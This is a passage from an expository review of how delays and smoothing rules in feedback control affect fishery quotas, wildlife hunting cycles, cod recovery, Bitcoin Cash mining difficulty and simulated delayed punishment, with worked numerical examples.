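Two other simulation studies varied the delay itself. Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, simulated a range of fisheries whose managers were slow to act on a depleted stock. Longer delays required larger cuts that lasted more years, while prompt action gave higher total catches. Delay led to collapse most often when a small stock produced disproportionately few young (depensation), or when the fleet caught juveniles and the assessment did not account for how the ease of catching fish changed with their number.

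In *How long can fisheries management delay action*, Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012) simulated 50 years of fishing on stocks whose growth rate changes with the environment. They ran the simulation 5,000 times for each delay from 0 to 15 years. When the growth rate fell by half over the 50 years, delays of less than five years had almost no effect on the total catch, but a 15-year delay reduced it by about 40 percent on average. When the growth rate rose by half, even a 15-year delay reduced the total catch by only about 5 percent.

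These delays could last longer than their stated length. Under a five-year delay, managers cut the catch only after scientists had recommended a lower one for five years in a row. A single higher recommendation raised the catch immediately and restarted the count. The simulated surveys had an error of about 20 percent, so one survey that overestimated the stock could postpone a cut for years.

Real delays are often long enough to do harm. Brown and colleagues found a delay of 15 to 25 years on Lake IJsselmeer in the Netherlands, where managers put off cuts to spare fishers a short-term loss. For orange roughy off south-eastern Australia, a debate over biological uncertainty took five to seven years. Assessments and scheduled reviews caused delays of up to five years, so the longest delays arose because people were reluctant to act on figures they already had.

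Brown and colleagues also calculated how much catch a fishery would lose if it compensated for a delay by always fishing less. To keep the risk of collapse at 5 percent, a fishery with a delay of under five years would have to give up less than 5 percent of its catch. With longer delays and a declining growth rate, it would have to give up about 15 percent.

### Cycles in deer and moose

Fryxell, Packer and colleagues (2010), in *Resource Management Cycles and the Sustainability of Harvested Wildlife Populations*, looked for such cycles in hunting records. Their model predicts that when hunters or managers respond weakly to changes in the number of animals, the population and the harvest will cycle over decades. It also predicts that hunting effort and quotas will lag far behind the animal population, and that the harvest will lag by less, presumably because it depends on both the number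 of hunters and the number of animals.

The team compared these predictions with records from one population of white-tailed deer in Canada and two of moose in Norway. According to Enviweb's *Hunting and fishing quotas should be used with care*, the three populations went through cycles of 8, 24 and 30 years, and hunters did not cut back until two to six years after numbers had fallen. Part of this delay is social. According to Inside Science's *The Unintended Effect Of Hunting Regulations* (2010), successful hunters bring friends the next time and unsuccessful ones put people off, so hunting can be most popular when the animals are already in decline, and quotas that change slowly make this worse.

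A weak response can cause cycles, even though small corrections worked better in the weekly example. Hunting pressure, like a fishing quota, changes how fast a population grows or shrinks. If the pressure adjusts only gradually, the population keeps moving in the wrong direction for years, much as it does under a tight cap on quota changes.

The timing roughly fits the theory. In the simplest delay equation, a cycle at the edge of stability lasts four times the lag, which would be 8 to 24 years for lags of two to six years. But the records are weaker evidence than the fit suggests, because according to Enviweb they cover 20 years, which is less than one full period of either of the two longer cycles.

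Moose in Newfoundland, where hunters are the only predators of adult moose, are a more contested case. In *Can Human Predation of Moose Cause Population Cycles?*, Ferguson and Messier (1996) described moose and hunters in central Newfoundland as being in a stable cycle of about 11 years. They attributed the cycle to the lag between moose numbers and the number of hunting licences, but said delayed changes in the food supply might also contribute.

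*Evidence of Carrying Capacity Effects in Newfoundland Moose* (Mercer and McLaren, 2002) describes a lag in allocating hunting licences. Hunters mailed in reports after the season, and staff finished processing them by June. By then the agency had already allocated the next season's licences, so what hunters saw one autumn could affect the hunt only about two years later.

But Mercer and McLaren doubt that hunting explains the whole pattern. Where moose were more numerous, hunters saw fewer young per female, which suggests that food or habitat was limiting them. Neither the number of licences nor the total days of hunting helped explain the differences in young per female. The effects of hunting and moose numbers are hard to separate in a record like this, because late licences and food shortages would each produce a decline shortly after a peak. The Newfoundland moose are therefore a plausible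 but uncertain example of a cycle caused by delay.

### Ducks: when old information cost little

The US Fish and Wildlife Service used to set the autumn's duck hunting rules after that year's count of breeding mallards. It then planned to move the decision about three months earlier, before the new count was in, to allow more time for public comment. Johnson, Fackler and colleagues (2016) simulated both timetables in *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States*.

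Each year the simulated agency chose a closed season or restrictive, moderate or liberal rules. These four options would kill about 1, 6, 10 and 11 percent of adult males, respectively. The agency aimed for the largest long-run average harvest, with a penalty if it expected fewer than 8.5 million birds. For each timetable, the team calculated the best choice in every situation, then ran 10,000 simulations of 50 years each with the resulting policy under each of four models of the mallard population.

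The older information made very little difference. The average population and the long-run harvest were nearly the same under both timetables. The population varied slightly more when the decision came first. Hunters took a little less in the early years, but the team traced this to differences in the starting conditions.

The agency made up for the missing count by using the previous count and the hunting rules it had set since then. After a restrictive season, for example, it expected more birds and could allow more hunting. The team in the weekly threshold example uses the same remedy when it subtracts the expected effect of its latest moves. The result therefore applies to a rule redesigned for late information, and doesn't show that an agency could keep its old rule and feed it old counts.

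Johnson and colleagues were surprised by how small the difference was, and suggest that this is because mallards recover quickly and the permitted harvest rates cover a narrow range. The lag was also only months long, and they expect longer lags to worsen performance. Two of the four models made a small difference more likely, because in them hunting at the permitted rates only replaces natural deaths and so doesn't affect the population. None of the four models had proved clearly best after about 20 years of use, so an agency's actual predictions would probably be worse than the simulated ones.

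### Pacific halibut: slow up, fast down

The International Pacific Halibut Commission sets halibut catch limits off the west coast of Canada and the United States. According to *International fishery regulations*, the US notice on the 2003 season, changes in the data had made it hard to compare the new stock estimate with the previous one, and the commission's staff was looking for a policy that would give steadier catches.

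The commission eventually adopted a rule known as Slow Up/Fast Down. If the recommended catch was above the current limit, the limit rose by a third of the difference, and if it was below, the limit fell by half. Unlike a cap, which blocks only large changes, this rule shrinks changes of every size proportionally.

For cuts, the rule worked just like Iceland's averaging formula, so it also left the limit too high whenever a stock kept shrinking. Because the halibut stock was in a long decline, the commission changed the rule to Slow Up/Full Down, which still applied only one third of each increase but applied every cut in full.

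The staff used the new version in its advice for 2012. The commission cut the commercial limit for Alaska by 21.5 percent, from 19,662 tonnes to 15,430. A cut half that size would have left the limit at about 17,500 tonnes. Halibut had also become smaller for their age, so the record does not show how much harm the half-cuts had done.

The commission later replaced this smoothing with an annual decision table, in which one line marks the catch under its current harvest policy. In November 2025, Hicks, Stewart and Wilson submitted a draft of a formal policy for adoption, with new closed-loop results (*IPHC Harvest Strategy Policy*, 2025).

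### Should cuts be faster than increases?

Kell and colleagues concluded from the roundfish tests that catches should change faster when a stock is low or declining than when it is high or growing. But they had tested only caps that limited increases and decreases equally, and they wrote that unequal caps would need a separate evaluation before anyone recommended them.

In nearly all cases studied, a 10 percent cap on quota changes helped stocks rebuild sooner at first because it limited increases from a low quota. Saithe later collapsed because the same cap limited cuts.

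Brown and colleagues also provide some indirect support. Their main simulations delayed quota cuts but made increases immediately, as managers under political pressure tend to do. For a time, managers of groundfish in Atlantic Canada made only half of each recommended cut but always granted increases in full. When Brown and colleagues also delayed increases, the risk of collapse was generally lower and the loss of catch was about the same. They did not simulate the combination that matters here, prompt cuts with slow increases.

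A small model can compare all the combinations. Let B(t) be the stock in year t, in thousand tonnes, and C(t) the catch:

B(t+1) = B(t) + 0.5 B(t) (1 − B(t)/1000) − C(t).

The rule sets the catch at 25 percent of the stock two years earlier, which holds the stock at 500 and the catch at 125. Suppose a disaster reduces the stock from 500 to 300 in year 0.

| Cap on yearly changes | Lowest stock | First year above 500 | Later peak | Catch over 20 years (million tonnes) |
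|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 10 | 521 | 2.16 |
| 10% on increases and cuts | 225 | 14 | 571 | 1.95 |
| 10% on increases only | 256 | 9 | 547 | 2.16 |
| 10% on cuts only | 225 | 14 | 523 | 1.98 |

Nearly all the harm comes from capping quota cuts, which makes the low point deeper, delays the recovery by four years and reduces the total catch by about 8 percent. Capping only the increases does not reduce the total catch over the 20 years and brings the stock back a year sooner, although the stock then overshoots by more.

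The difference can also determine whether the stock survives. If the disaster reduces the stock to 200 instead of 300, it recovers under the rules without a cap on cuts, but with a 10 percent cap the fleet catches the last fish in year 3.

In the model, managers measure the stock exactly but late. When the measurements are also noisy, slow increases reduce the average catch limit, because the limit follows low estimates more closely than high ones. If the recommended catch is alternately 15 percent too high and 15 percent too low, the average limit is about 4 percent below the correct level under Slow Up/Fast Down and 10 percent below it under Slow Up/Full Down. A fishery would lose this catch every year, including years when the stock was in no danger. Kell and colleagues' version, which calls for fast changes when a stock is low or declining, would avoid some of that loss, but managers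 would need to recognise a decline in time.

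## Atlantic cod: when easing the pressure does not restore the stock

Depleted Atlantic cod stocks have often failed to grow back as managers expected when they cut fishing quotas. Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, examined 19 collapsed stocks and found that only two had fully recovered. Six were recovering and eleven were still depleted, some after more than 20 years. One possible reason is hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its earlier state when the cause of the change is removed.

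### The folded curve

Under a given level of fishing pressure, a stock normally settles at one size, which is smaller when the pressure is higher. But if a small stock has trouble growing, for example because other fish eat most of its young, the curve of stock size against fishing pressure can fold into an S. Over part of the range of fishing pressure, the stock can then settle at either of two sizes, depending on its history.

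The simplest equation for such a fold is

z³ − bz = a,

where z stands for the size of the stock, a falls as fishing pressure rises, and b sets the depth of the fold. For an invented stock, let b = 3 and a = 3 − 10F, where F is the fishing pressure, and let the stock be 250 + 100z thousand tonnes.

| Fishing pressure | Stock while pressure rises (thousand tonnes) | Stock while pressure falls again (thousand tonnes) |
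|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 455 | 455 |
| 0.2 | 438 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 423 | 77 |
| 0.4 | 403 | 62 |
| 0.55 | 45 | 45 |

The stock collapses when the pressure passes 0.5, but recovers only when the pressure drops below 0.1.

Now suppose that managers aim for 423 thousand tonnes at a pressure of 0.3, and cut the pressure by 0.05 for every 100 thousand tonnes that the stock is short. They measure the stock exactly and without delay. If a bad year reduces it to 300 thousand tonnes, the rule brings it back to the target. But if the fleet fishes too hard for a few years, perhaps because of an overestimate like Iceland's in 1998, and the stock collapses to 50 thousand tonnes, the rule cuts the pressure only to about 0.11, which is slightly too high for a recovery. As the stock grows a little, the rule allows more pressure, and the stock settles at 113 thousand tonnes with a pressure of 0.145. Under this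 rule, the stock returns to the target if it is above 213 thousand tonnes and otherwise stays small permanently.

A stronger rule, one that cuts the pressure by more than 0.075 for every missing 100 thousand tonnes, would prevent the stock from settling at a small size. This conflicts with the advice to make weak corrections when signals arrive late. A designer facing both problems could use a mild rule near the target and a separate rule that nearly closes the fishery when the stock is low and keeps it that way until the stock is well past the dividing line.

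The fold can also change depth. If b drops from 3 to 1, the collapse and recovery thresholds move to 0.34 and 0.26, and when b reaches zero, the fold disappears. Mathematicians call the surface, with a and b both varying, a cusp.

### Fitting the curve to cod

Sguotti and colleagues fitted this equation, with random noise added, to each stock's history. They let a depend on fishing mortality and b on sea surface temperature, except in the eastern Baltic, where they used the extent of water without oxygen. Sixteen of the 19 models passed their validity checks. Temperature or oxygen had a significant effect in 13 of these and fishing in seven. In ten stocks, warmer water significantly deepened the fold, which would explain why reducing fishing did not bring the cod back. In the northeast Arctic and off Iceland, where cod live near the cold end of their range, warming had the opposite effect.

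The model for northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, is a reason for caution. It has the best fit, with a pseudo-R² of 0.94, but its fishing coefficient is positive and significant, which taken literally means that more fishing produces more cod. This is probably because Canada closed the fishery after the collapse, so low fishing and a small stock occurred together for decades. The coefficient has the wrong sign in six of the seven western Atlantic stocks, although it is significant in only two.

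A fitted cusp model can show that a stock's history looks like jumps between two levels, and roughly which conditions accompanied them. Showing that both levels are stable under the same conditions would require holding the sea's temperature fixed and repeating the experiment, which nobody can do. Sguotti and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot reveal the ecological causes and that it does not account well for how each year's stock depends on the previous year's. Fishing mortality and stock size are also less independent than they look, because both estimates come from the same assessment. An overestimate of the stock therefore tends to make fishing look lighter than it was.

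### Warming, predators or too much fishing

*Tipping point realized in cod fishery* (Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues, 2021) examines cod in the western Baltic, where fishing mortality fell to record lows from 2016 to 2018 but the spawning stock did not grow. The researchers concluded that low productivity explained this apparent hysteresis. The stock was producing far fewer young, and fishing mortality divided by the number of young fish was at a record high. This adjustment partly guarantees the result, since a small stock produces few young and so raises the ratio, but it does show that a fishing rate can be low by past standards and still too high for the stock.

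The team nevertheless describes the stock as past a tipping point and its low state as probably irreversible. But in their own cusp model, warming flattened the fold, and recent years lie outside it, where each combination of fishing and temperature has only one stable stock size. The cod would then be scarce because of present conditions, whatever their history, and the change would be irreversible only in the sense that the Baltic is unlikely to cool. Managers might need only one severe but temporary closure to restore a stock caught in a fold, but if the water has become too warm, they need to keep catches lower for as long as it stays warm.

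Predation could produce a true fold. Large cod eat smaller fish that eat cod eggs and larvae or compete with young cod. Once the large cod are gone, the smaller fish can multiply and keep the stock from recovering. Sguotti and colleagues mention this kind of feedback as another possible cause of hysteresis, but their model does not test it.

The simplest explanation is that fishing never fell far enough. In the western Baltic, ministers set quotas above the scientific advice year after year. Forecasts of the spawning stock were sometimes more than 60 percent too high. The fleet generally landed much less than its quota allowed, so the quota hardly restricted it.

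The same explanation is possible for the North Sea. Blöcker, Gutte and colleagues (2023), in *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management*, compared the paths of six stocks as fishing rose and then fell. All but haddock took a different path as fishing fell than they had as it rose. Plaice, saithe and cod responded to changes in fishing after three, four and five years respectively, and the team shifted the data by these lags before comparing the paths. Without that step, delay alone would make the paths differ, because a stock that responds five years late keeps shrinking after fishing begins to ease. Shifting the data by a fixed number of years may not remove the whole effect of the delay if a stock responds gradually.

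Plaice and hake stocks later reached record sizes, so recovering along a different path from the decline does not necessarily mean that a stock is stuck at low numbers. Part of the growth in hake came from fish arriving from the west. Cod stayed scarce, but fishing mortality was still above its target, so we can't tell whether cod would have recovered if the target had been met.

### Northern cod after the moratorium

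Canada imposed a moratorium on northern cod in 1992, when the stock had fallen by 99 percent. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. Barry Darby, a retired fisherman interviewed in *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026), recalled that people expected the fish back within a few years, but the moratorium lasted 32 years.

Some fishing continued. According to The Conversation's *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on northern cod fishing*, small inshore boats could catch cod in most years from 1998, and a recreational fishery opened in 2006. But these catches probably do not explain the slow recovery since then. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that fishing has killed less than 5 percent of cod aged five and over each year since 2004, while natural causes have killed about 37 percent in an average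 year since 1995. The department links most of the natural deaths since 2010 to a shortage of capelin, which collapsed in 1991. The cod stock grew in 2025, when capelin were near their highest level since the collapse. Scarce food could therefore explain much of the delay without a fold.

The fishery reopened after scientists revised both their estimate of the stock and the threshold below which the department classes it as critical. In 2023 they added survey data going back to 1954 to their model, which indicated that the stock had historically been less productive than they had thought, so they lowered the threshold. According to The Conversation, the new analysis put the stock above the threshold from 2016 onwards, although the stock had hardly grown in recent years. The Government of Canada (2024) then ended the moratorium with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. It raised the limit to 38,000 tonnes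 in June 2025 and 59,000 in June 2026.

| Year | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | Catch limit (thousand tonnes) | Limit as share of spawning stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 338 | 18 | 5% |
| 2025 | 449 | 38 | 8% |
| 2026 | 542 | 59 | 11% |

The stock estimates come from the 2026 assessment, which gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is now in the "healthy" zone. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) objects that the new label reflects changed thresholds rather than a meaningful increase in cod. That overstates the case if the estimated growth of 60 percent in two years is real. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass supports. The biomass estimate is also uncertain. The department left out tagging data from 2020 onwards because they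 conflicted with the surveys and catches, and it does not yet know why fishers returned fewer tags than expected.

A lower threshold may be correct if the sea now supports fewer cod. But if scientists keep recalculating the threshold from the productivity of a depressed stock, they may come to treat a long collapse as normal.

The latest increase carries a moderate risk. If catches outside the commercial limit stay near 5,000 tonnes, the total catch will be about 64,000 tonnes. At that level, the department's projections give a 44 percent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21 percent if nobody fishes. They give a 5 percent chance that the stock will be back in the critical zone. These figures assume that capelin numbers, which are hard to predict, stay at recent levels.

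Two neighbouring stocks have not recovered. Cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990, and in 2025 they were at 30 percent of the level needed to leave it, according to an update by Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026). Cod off Newfoundland's south coast have been in the critical zone since 2000. In November, Ardis (2026) reported in *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* that the future of their commercial fishery was still uncertain.

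### US rules that force a cut

Since 1996, US law has required managers to rebuild any federally managed stock that falls below a set level, often half the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. They must cut the catch under a plan that has at least a 50 percent chance of restoring the stock to that full biomass within ten years. They may take longer only for biological reasons.

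Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, measured the effect by comparing US stocks under rebuilding plans with two other groups. One was European Union stocks that fell below a similar level between 1996 and 2016, mostly before the EU had comparable rules. Six to ten years after falling below that level, the US stocks were on average 52 percent larger than if they had followed the European trend. The standard error implies a range of roughly 16 to 100 percent. In the first five years, the difference was only about 10 percent and could have been due to chance.

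The other group was US stocks that fell below the line before 1989, when the law did not require rebuilding. Their biomass fell by a further 45 percent over the following five to ten years, while stocks that fell below the line after 1995 grew by 98 percent. For stocks with data from both periods, Frank and Oremus estimate a gain of 164 percent relative to the earlier period. Markets and fishing technology changed between the periods, so the European comparison probably better shows the size of the effect.

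Fishers' losses are harder to measure. In the European comparison, catches seem to have dipped and then returned to about their old level, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out large changes in either direction. Catches from stocks that managers declared rebuilt rose by 37 percent in the first year afterwards. For at least 69 percent of these stocks, revenue since the decline was worth more than the team's estimates of revenue without the law. This calculation leaves out stocks that never recovered, so it is better evidence about successful plans than about the policy as a whole.

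Another group of US stocks never received a plan because scientists only later defined the levels they had fallen below, yet these stocks grew about as much as those with plans. Frank and Oremus attribute this growth to limits on other species caught in the same nets, and catches of the stocks without plans did drop sharply. But some of these stocks might have recovered anyway.

The average effect also covers many species, so it does not rule out a fold in a few of them. The trigger forces a cut while a stock may still be large enough to recover, which is when a cut would do the most good if there is a fold. But the cut helps only if fishers catch less. In New England they often exceeded their limits, and the stocks where they did so by more tended to shrink. Before 2000, catches did not fall consistently when a stock crossed the trigger. From 2000 on, they fell by 30 to 60 percent on average,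 and most of the measured recovery comes from stocks that crossed it then.

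## Bitcoin Cash in 2017: miners who reacted to the rule

Unlike cod under a fishing quota, people can time their behavior to a rule they understand. In the autumn of 2017, miners of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Cash repeatedly left, waited for its rules to make mining cheap, and returned together. The currency was meant to add a block of transactions every ten minutes, but it alternated between adding one every minute or two and going hours with almost none.

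### Mining difficulty

Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash record payments in blocks. Miners' computers compete to add the next block by guessing the answer to a puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Difficulty is the average number of guesses it takes to find a block. If the miners' computing power doubles and the difficulty stays the same, blocks arrive twice as fast.

The software cannot observe the total computing power, so it adjusts the difficulty according to how long recent blocks took. Bitcoin does this after every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks:

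new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks / time taken by the last 2,016 blocks).

One adjustment can change the difficulty by at most a factor of four. The lag is a fixed number of blocks, so it lasts longer when blocks slow down. If nine tenths of the computing power leaves just after an adjustment, the next one comes after 20 weeks instead of two.

### The emergency rule

In August 2017, a dispute over block size split Bitcoin Cash from Bitcoin. The same machines could mine either currency, and Bitcoin Cash was worth much less. If its coin was worth a tenth of a bitcoin, mining it paid better only while its difficulty was below a tenth of Bitcoin's. Above that level, miners seeking profit would leave, and the ordinary rule might take months to lower the difficulty.

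Bitcoin Cash therefore kept the ordinary rule and added an emergency one. According to *On Bitcoin Cash's Target Recalculation Functions* (Garay and Shen, 2021), the difficulty fell by 20 percent if six blocks had taken more than 12 hours. It could fall again with each new block, but it could rise only at the next ordinary adjustment.

A simplified example shows the resulting cycle. Suppose the coin is worth a tenth of a bitcoin, and one unit of computing power or difficulty is 1% of Bitcoin's, which stays fixed. Loyal miners have 1 unit of power and never leave. Switching miners have 40 units and go wherever mining pays better. At a difficulty of 1, one unit of power finds a block every ten minutes. The table starts just after an ordinary adjustment has driven the switching miners away.

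| Hours elapsed | Blocks found | Difficulty | Computing power | Minutes per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.0 | 1 | 290 |
| 14.5 | 3 | 23.2 | 1 | 232 |
| 18.4 | 4 | 18.6 | 1 | 186 |
| 21.5 | 5 | 14.8 | 1 | 148 |
| 23.9 | 6 | 11.9 | 1 | 119 |
| 25.9 | 7 | 9.5 | 41 | 2.3 |
| 26.0 | 8 | 7.6 | 41 | 1.9 |
| 88.0 | 2,016 | 29.0 | 1 | 290 |

After three slow blocks, the last six have taken more than 12 hours and the cuts begin. The fifth cut takes the difficulty below 10, and the switching miners return together. A sixth cut follows after they return because the last six blocks still include slow ones. The miners then find about 2,000 blocks in 62 hours. At the next ordinary adjustment, 2,016 blocks have taken 88 hours instead of 336, so the difficulty rises by a factor of 3.8. This increase makes the miners leave, although the new level would be reasonable if they stayed.

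The emergency rule could work only if some miners kept mining at a loss, because the difficulty could change only when someone found a block. But if too many stayed, blocks would come too quickly to trigger the cuts. Bitcoin Magazine's *Miners Are Milking Bcash's Difficulty Adjustments (and Why This Is a Problem)* concluded that some miners were either acting against their short-term interest or coordinating to trigger the rule. With good timing, they could reduce the difficulty by about 75 percent within a day, roughly the effect of six 20 percent cuts.

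### What happened to blocks and miners

In *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019), Kwon, Kim and colleagues tracked computing power, prices and difficulty from the split onwards. In episodes around the start of October 2017, miners found 2,016 blocks in only three days. At other times, a single block could take about four hours. The share of the two currencies' combined computing power that switched back and forth rose from almost nothing to nearly 40 percent in the early cycles, and passed 50 percent in November.

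Bitcoin Cash had very little protection against attack when the switching miners were away. From 2 to 4 October only five miners were active, and two accounts produced about 70 percent of the blocks. Kwon and colleagues estimate that an attacker with 1 to 2 percent of the combined computing power could have spent the same coins twice.

Bitcoin Magazine reported that new Bitcoin Cash coins entered circulation about four times too fast, close to the factor of 3.8 in the example. This benefited miners at the expense of people who already held coins. Bitcoin users also suffered, because Bitcoin's blocks slowed and its fees rose whenever miners left for Bitcoin Cash.

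### The 144-block average

On 13 November 2017, Bitcoin Cash replaced both rules with one that recalculated the difficulty after every block, using roughly the last 144 blocks, or one day:

difficulty = 10 minutes × (sum of the last 144 difficulties / time those blocks took).

Bitcoin Cash Node's *November 13th Bitcoin Cash Hardfork Technical Details* (2017) sets limits on the time used in the formula, so the result stays between half and twice the window's average difficulty.

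The multi-day floods and droughts ended. Kwon and colleagues found that some miners still switched in December, but they had to switch much more often to profit, and switching did not return to its earlier scale. Large price changes could still disturb the currency. A simulation in *Using Economic Risk to Model Miner Hash Rate Allocation* found that a 50 percent price drop could lengthen the time between blocks by half for at least a day.

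The faster rule also passed part of a disturbance on to Bitcoin. BitMEX Research's *The Bitcoin Cash Difficulty Adjustment Mechanism* (2017) describes a case in which the price of Bitcoin Cash doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 bitcoin. Bitcoin Cash returns to ten-minute blocks within about a day, while Bitcoin's blocks take 12.5 minutes until its own difficulty adjusts, up to two weeks later.

A smaller daily cycle remained. *Unstable Throughput* (Ilie, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found that blocks took ten minutes on average over a day, but that Bitcoin Cash had far more hours than Bitcoin with either many blocks or none. The number of blocks in one hour was also correlated with the number 24 hours later on Bitcoin Cash, but not on Bitcoin.

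### Why a moving average can keep a cycle going

Each new block pushes the oldest one out of the 144-block window, and both affect the difficulty. If the difficulties in the window are similar, the relative change from one block to the next is approximately

(time of the block leaving − time of the block entering) / 1,440 minutes.

A burst of fast blocks correctly raises the difficulty when it enters the window. When the burst leaves the window a day later, the difficulty falls again, even if miners' computing power hasn't changed.

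Suppose a window contains 20 blocks that took two minutes each and 124 that took ten, for a total of 1,280 minutes. As ten-minute blocks replace the fast ones, the total returns to 1,440 minutes and the difficulty falls by 11 percent in a little over three hours. Miners who watch for blocks that are cheap to mine then return and produce another burst of fast blocks, which leaves the window a day later.

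The average also reflects the computing power at the middle of the window, about 12 hours earlier. Ilie and colleagues point out that this delay gives switching miners time to find many blocks while the difficulty is still low.

### How strongly miners respond

The same rule can be stable with one group of miners and unstable with another. Suppose that when the reward for a guess falls by 1 percent, ε percent of the computing power leaves. If Bitcoin's difficulty is 1 percent too high, the reward is about 1 percent too low and blocks take about (1 + ε) percent too long. The ordinary rule then cuts the difficulty by (1 + ε) percent, which leaves it ε percent too low.

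The error therefore changes sign at each adjustment and shrinks only if ε is below 1. Because the gain is 1 + ε, this means the gain must be below 2, the same limit as for the weekly threshold rule without a lag.

Kawaguchi and Noda (2021), in *Algorithmic Competition and Coordination Failure between Cryptocurrencies*, estimated ε at 0.6 for Bitcoin and 5.4 for Bitcoin Cash. They used about three months of data from 2020, during which each currency halved the number of new coins per block, as scheduled. If Bitcoin Cash used Bitcoin's rule, a 1 percent error in its difficulty would thus become a 5.4 percent error in the other direction.

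In Kawaguchi and Noda's simulation of Bitcoin's May 2020 halving, Bitcoin Cash collapses if it uses Bitcoin's rule. Many miners join while its difficulty is low, the next adjustment makes mining too hard, and the remaining miners never reach the following adjustment. Kawaguchi and Noda attribute Bitcoin's low figure to loyal miners, but in a forum discussion, *Empirical analysis of the ASERT's performance*, one of the researchers agreed that the data show only how miners respond as a group.

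They also report that the 144-block rule is stable for any ε below 144. This is compatible with the daily cycle because a stable system can still take a long time to settle. Putting ε = 5.4 into the 144-block formula gives a swing that repeats about every 28 hours and loses only about 30 percent of its size each time. Finding a block is partly luck, so random runs of fast or slow blocks keep starting new swings. The calculation assumes that miners respond smoothly, and the swings can be larger if many switch at the same profit level.

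### The exponential rule of November 2020

In November 2020, Bitcoin Cash adopted a rule that compares the latest block with a fixed schedule of one block every ten minutes:

difficulty = starting difficulty × 2^((scheduled time − actual time) / 2 days).

If the chain is two days ahead of schedule, the difficulty is twice its starting value. The rule is a form of integral control, because the distance from the schedule is the sum of all past errors. If computing power doubles permanently, blocks come too fast until the chain is two days ahead, and then they take ten minutes again.

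Each new block changes the difficulty according to its own time alone, so no old block causes an echo by dropping out later. With ε = 5.4, every block removes about 1.5 percent of the remaining error, so the error halves in under eight hours without overshooting. freetrader, Toomim and colleagues (2020) chose two days in the rule's specification, *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)*, because simulations showed that this balanced random noise against the need to respond quickly. Garay and Shen recommend three days for a formal guarantee of security, although they too find that the exponential rule copes better than the moving average when computing power fluctuates strongly.

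Ilie and colleagues simulated 100,000 blocks under an exponential rule and another 100,000 under the 144-block moving average. Both simulations had two groups of switching miners, each with four times the power of the loyal miners. Under the moving average, block counts separated by multiples of 24 hours were correlated. Under the exponential rule, this correlation disappeared, and quiet hours tended to follow busy ones. *Miners' Reward Elasticity and Stability of Competing Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* reports that the exponential rule is stable no matter how strongly miners respond.

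The early results were more modest. *ASERT*, a discussion among Bitcoin Cash developers, shows somewhat smoother difficulty in data to February 2021, but users were still complaining about blocks that took an hour or more. Some of these blocks are unavoidable, because even with constant computing power and the right difficulty, about one block in 400 takes more than an hour, or about one every three days.

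Bitcoin still uses its original rule. *An Economic Analysis of Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms in Proof-of-Work Blockchain Systems* (Noda, Okumura and Hashimoto, 2025) finds that miners with high costs profit from the rule's instability and may oppose a reform that would help users. It also warns that a steep fall in price could disrupt Bitcoin.

### Simulated agents and late punishment

Itkin asked whether delayed punishment alone can produce such cycles. In the model, agents benefit from "radical" behavior but risk punishment. An institution measures how much radical behavior there is and, after a delay, uses this measurement, called the alarm level, to set the probability of punishment.

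The probability follows an S-shaped curve. On a steep curve, a small rise in the alarm takes punishment from rare to almost certain. Sharper enforcement therefore has a higher gain, and the stability limit for the delay equation gives

longest stable delay = π / (2 k a x(1 − x)(1 − a/C)).

Here k is the sharpness, a the net benefit of radical behavior, C the cost of being punished, and x the share of radical agents at equilibrium. In Itkin's numerical example, with a = 2, C = 7 and k = 10, the limit is 0.47 time units. Doubling k to 20 reduces it to about 0.25.

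Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behavior. Fixed-policy agents chose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents responded immediately to the latest available alarm level and had no memory. Learning agents estimated the long-run value of each choice from past rewards and punishments.

A run counted as a runaway if the radical share exceeded 40 percent at any point in its second half. In these runs the share swung widely rather than growing without limit, and the average radical share in the second half never exceeded 30 percent. The table shows the percentage of runaways among 50 runs for each combination.

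| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 14 | 0 | 96 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | 66 |

The reactive agents give the clearest evidence that delay caused the instability, because all their runs were stable without it. The change was abrupt, with 90 percent of runs stable at a delay of two steps and 62 percent running away at three. When the alarm dropped, reactive agents immediately shifted toward more radical behavior, and the punishment came too late to stop them. The fixed-policy result follows from the design, since agents that ignore the alarm cannot form a feedback loop with it.

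Sharper enforcement also made learning agents less stable. At a delay of 15 steps, runaways rose from 16 percent of runs at a sharpness of 3 to 52 percent at 10 and 64 percent at 40.

In another test, Itkin added a regulator that learned how hard to punish. It received the same late alarm as everyone else, and its reward was higher when there were fewer radical agents and it used less force. With learning agents and a delay of six steps, runaways fell from 32 to 20 percent of runs, while smaller oscillations rose from 32 to 40 percent. The share of stable runs rose only from 36 to 40 percent. With 50 runs in each group, the fall in runaways could be due to chance, and Itkin treats the result as exploratory.

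The percentages depend heavily on how a runaway is defined. At a delay of 20, raising the threshold from 30 to 50 percent radical agents lowers the reactive group's runaway rate from 100 to 64 percent. The three groups kept the same ranking after this change and in a test on a denser network. But the simulated agents cannot communicate or plan together, there is only one alarm, and a simulated step does not correspond to a set length of time in a real institution.

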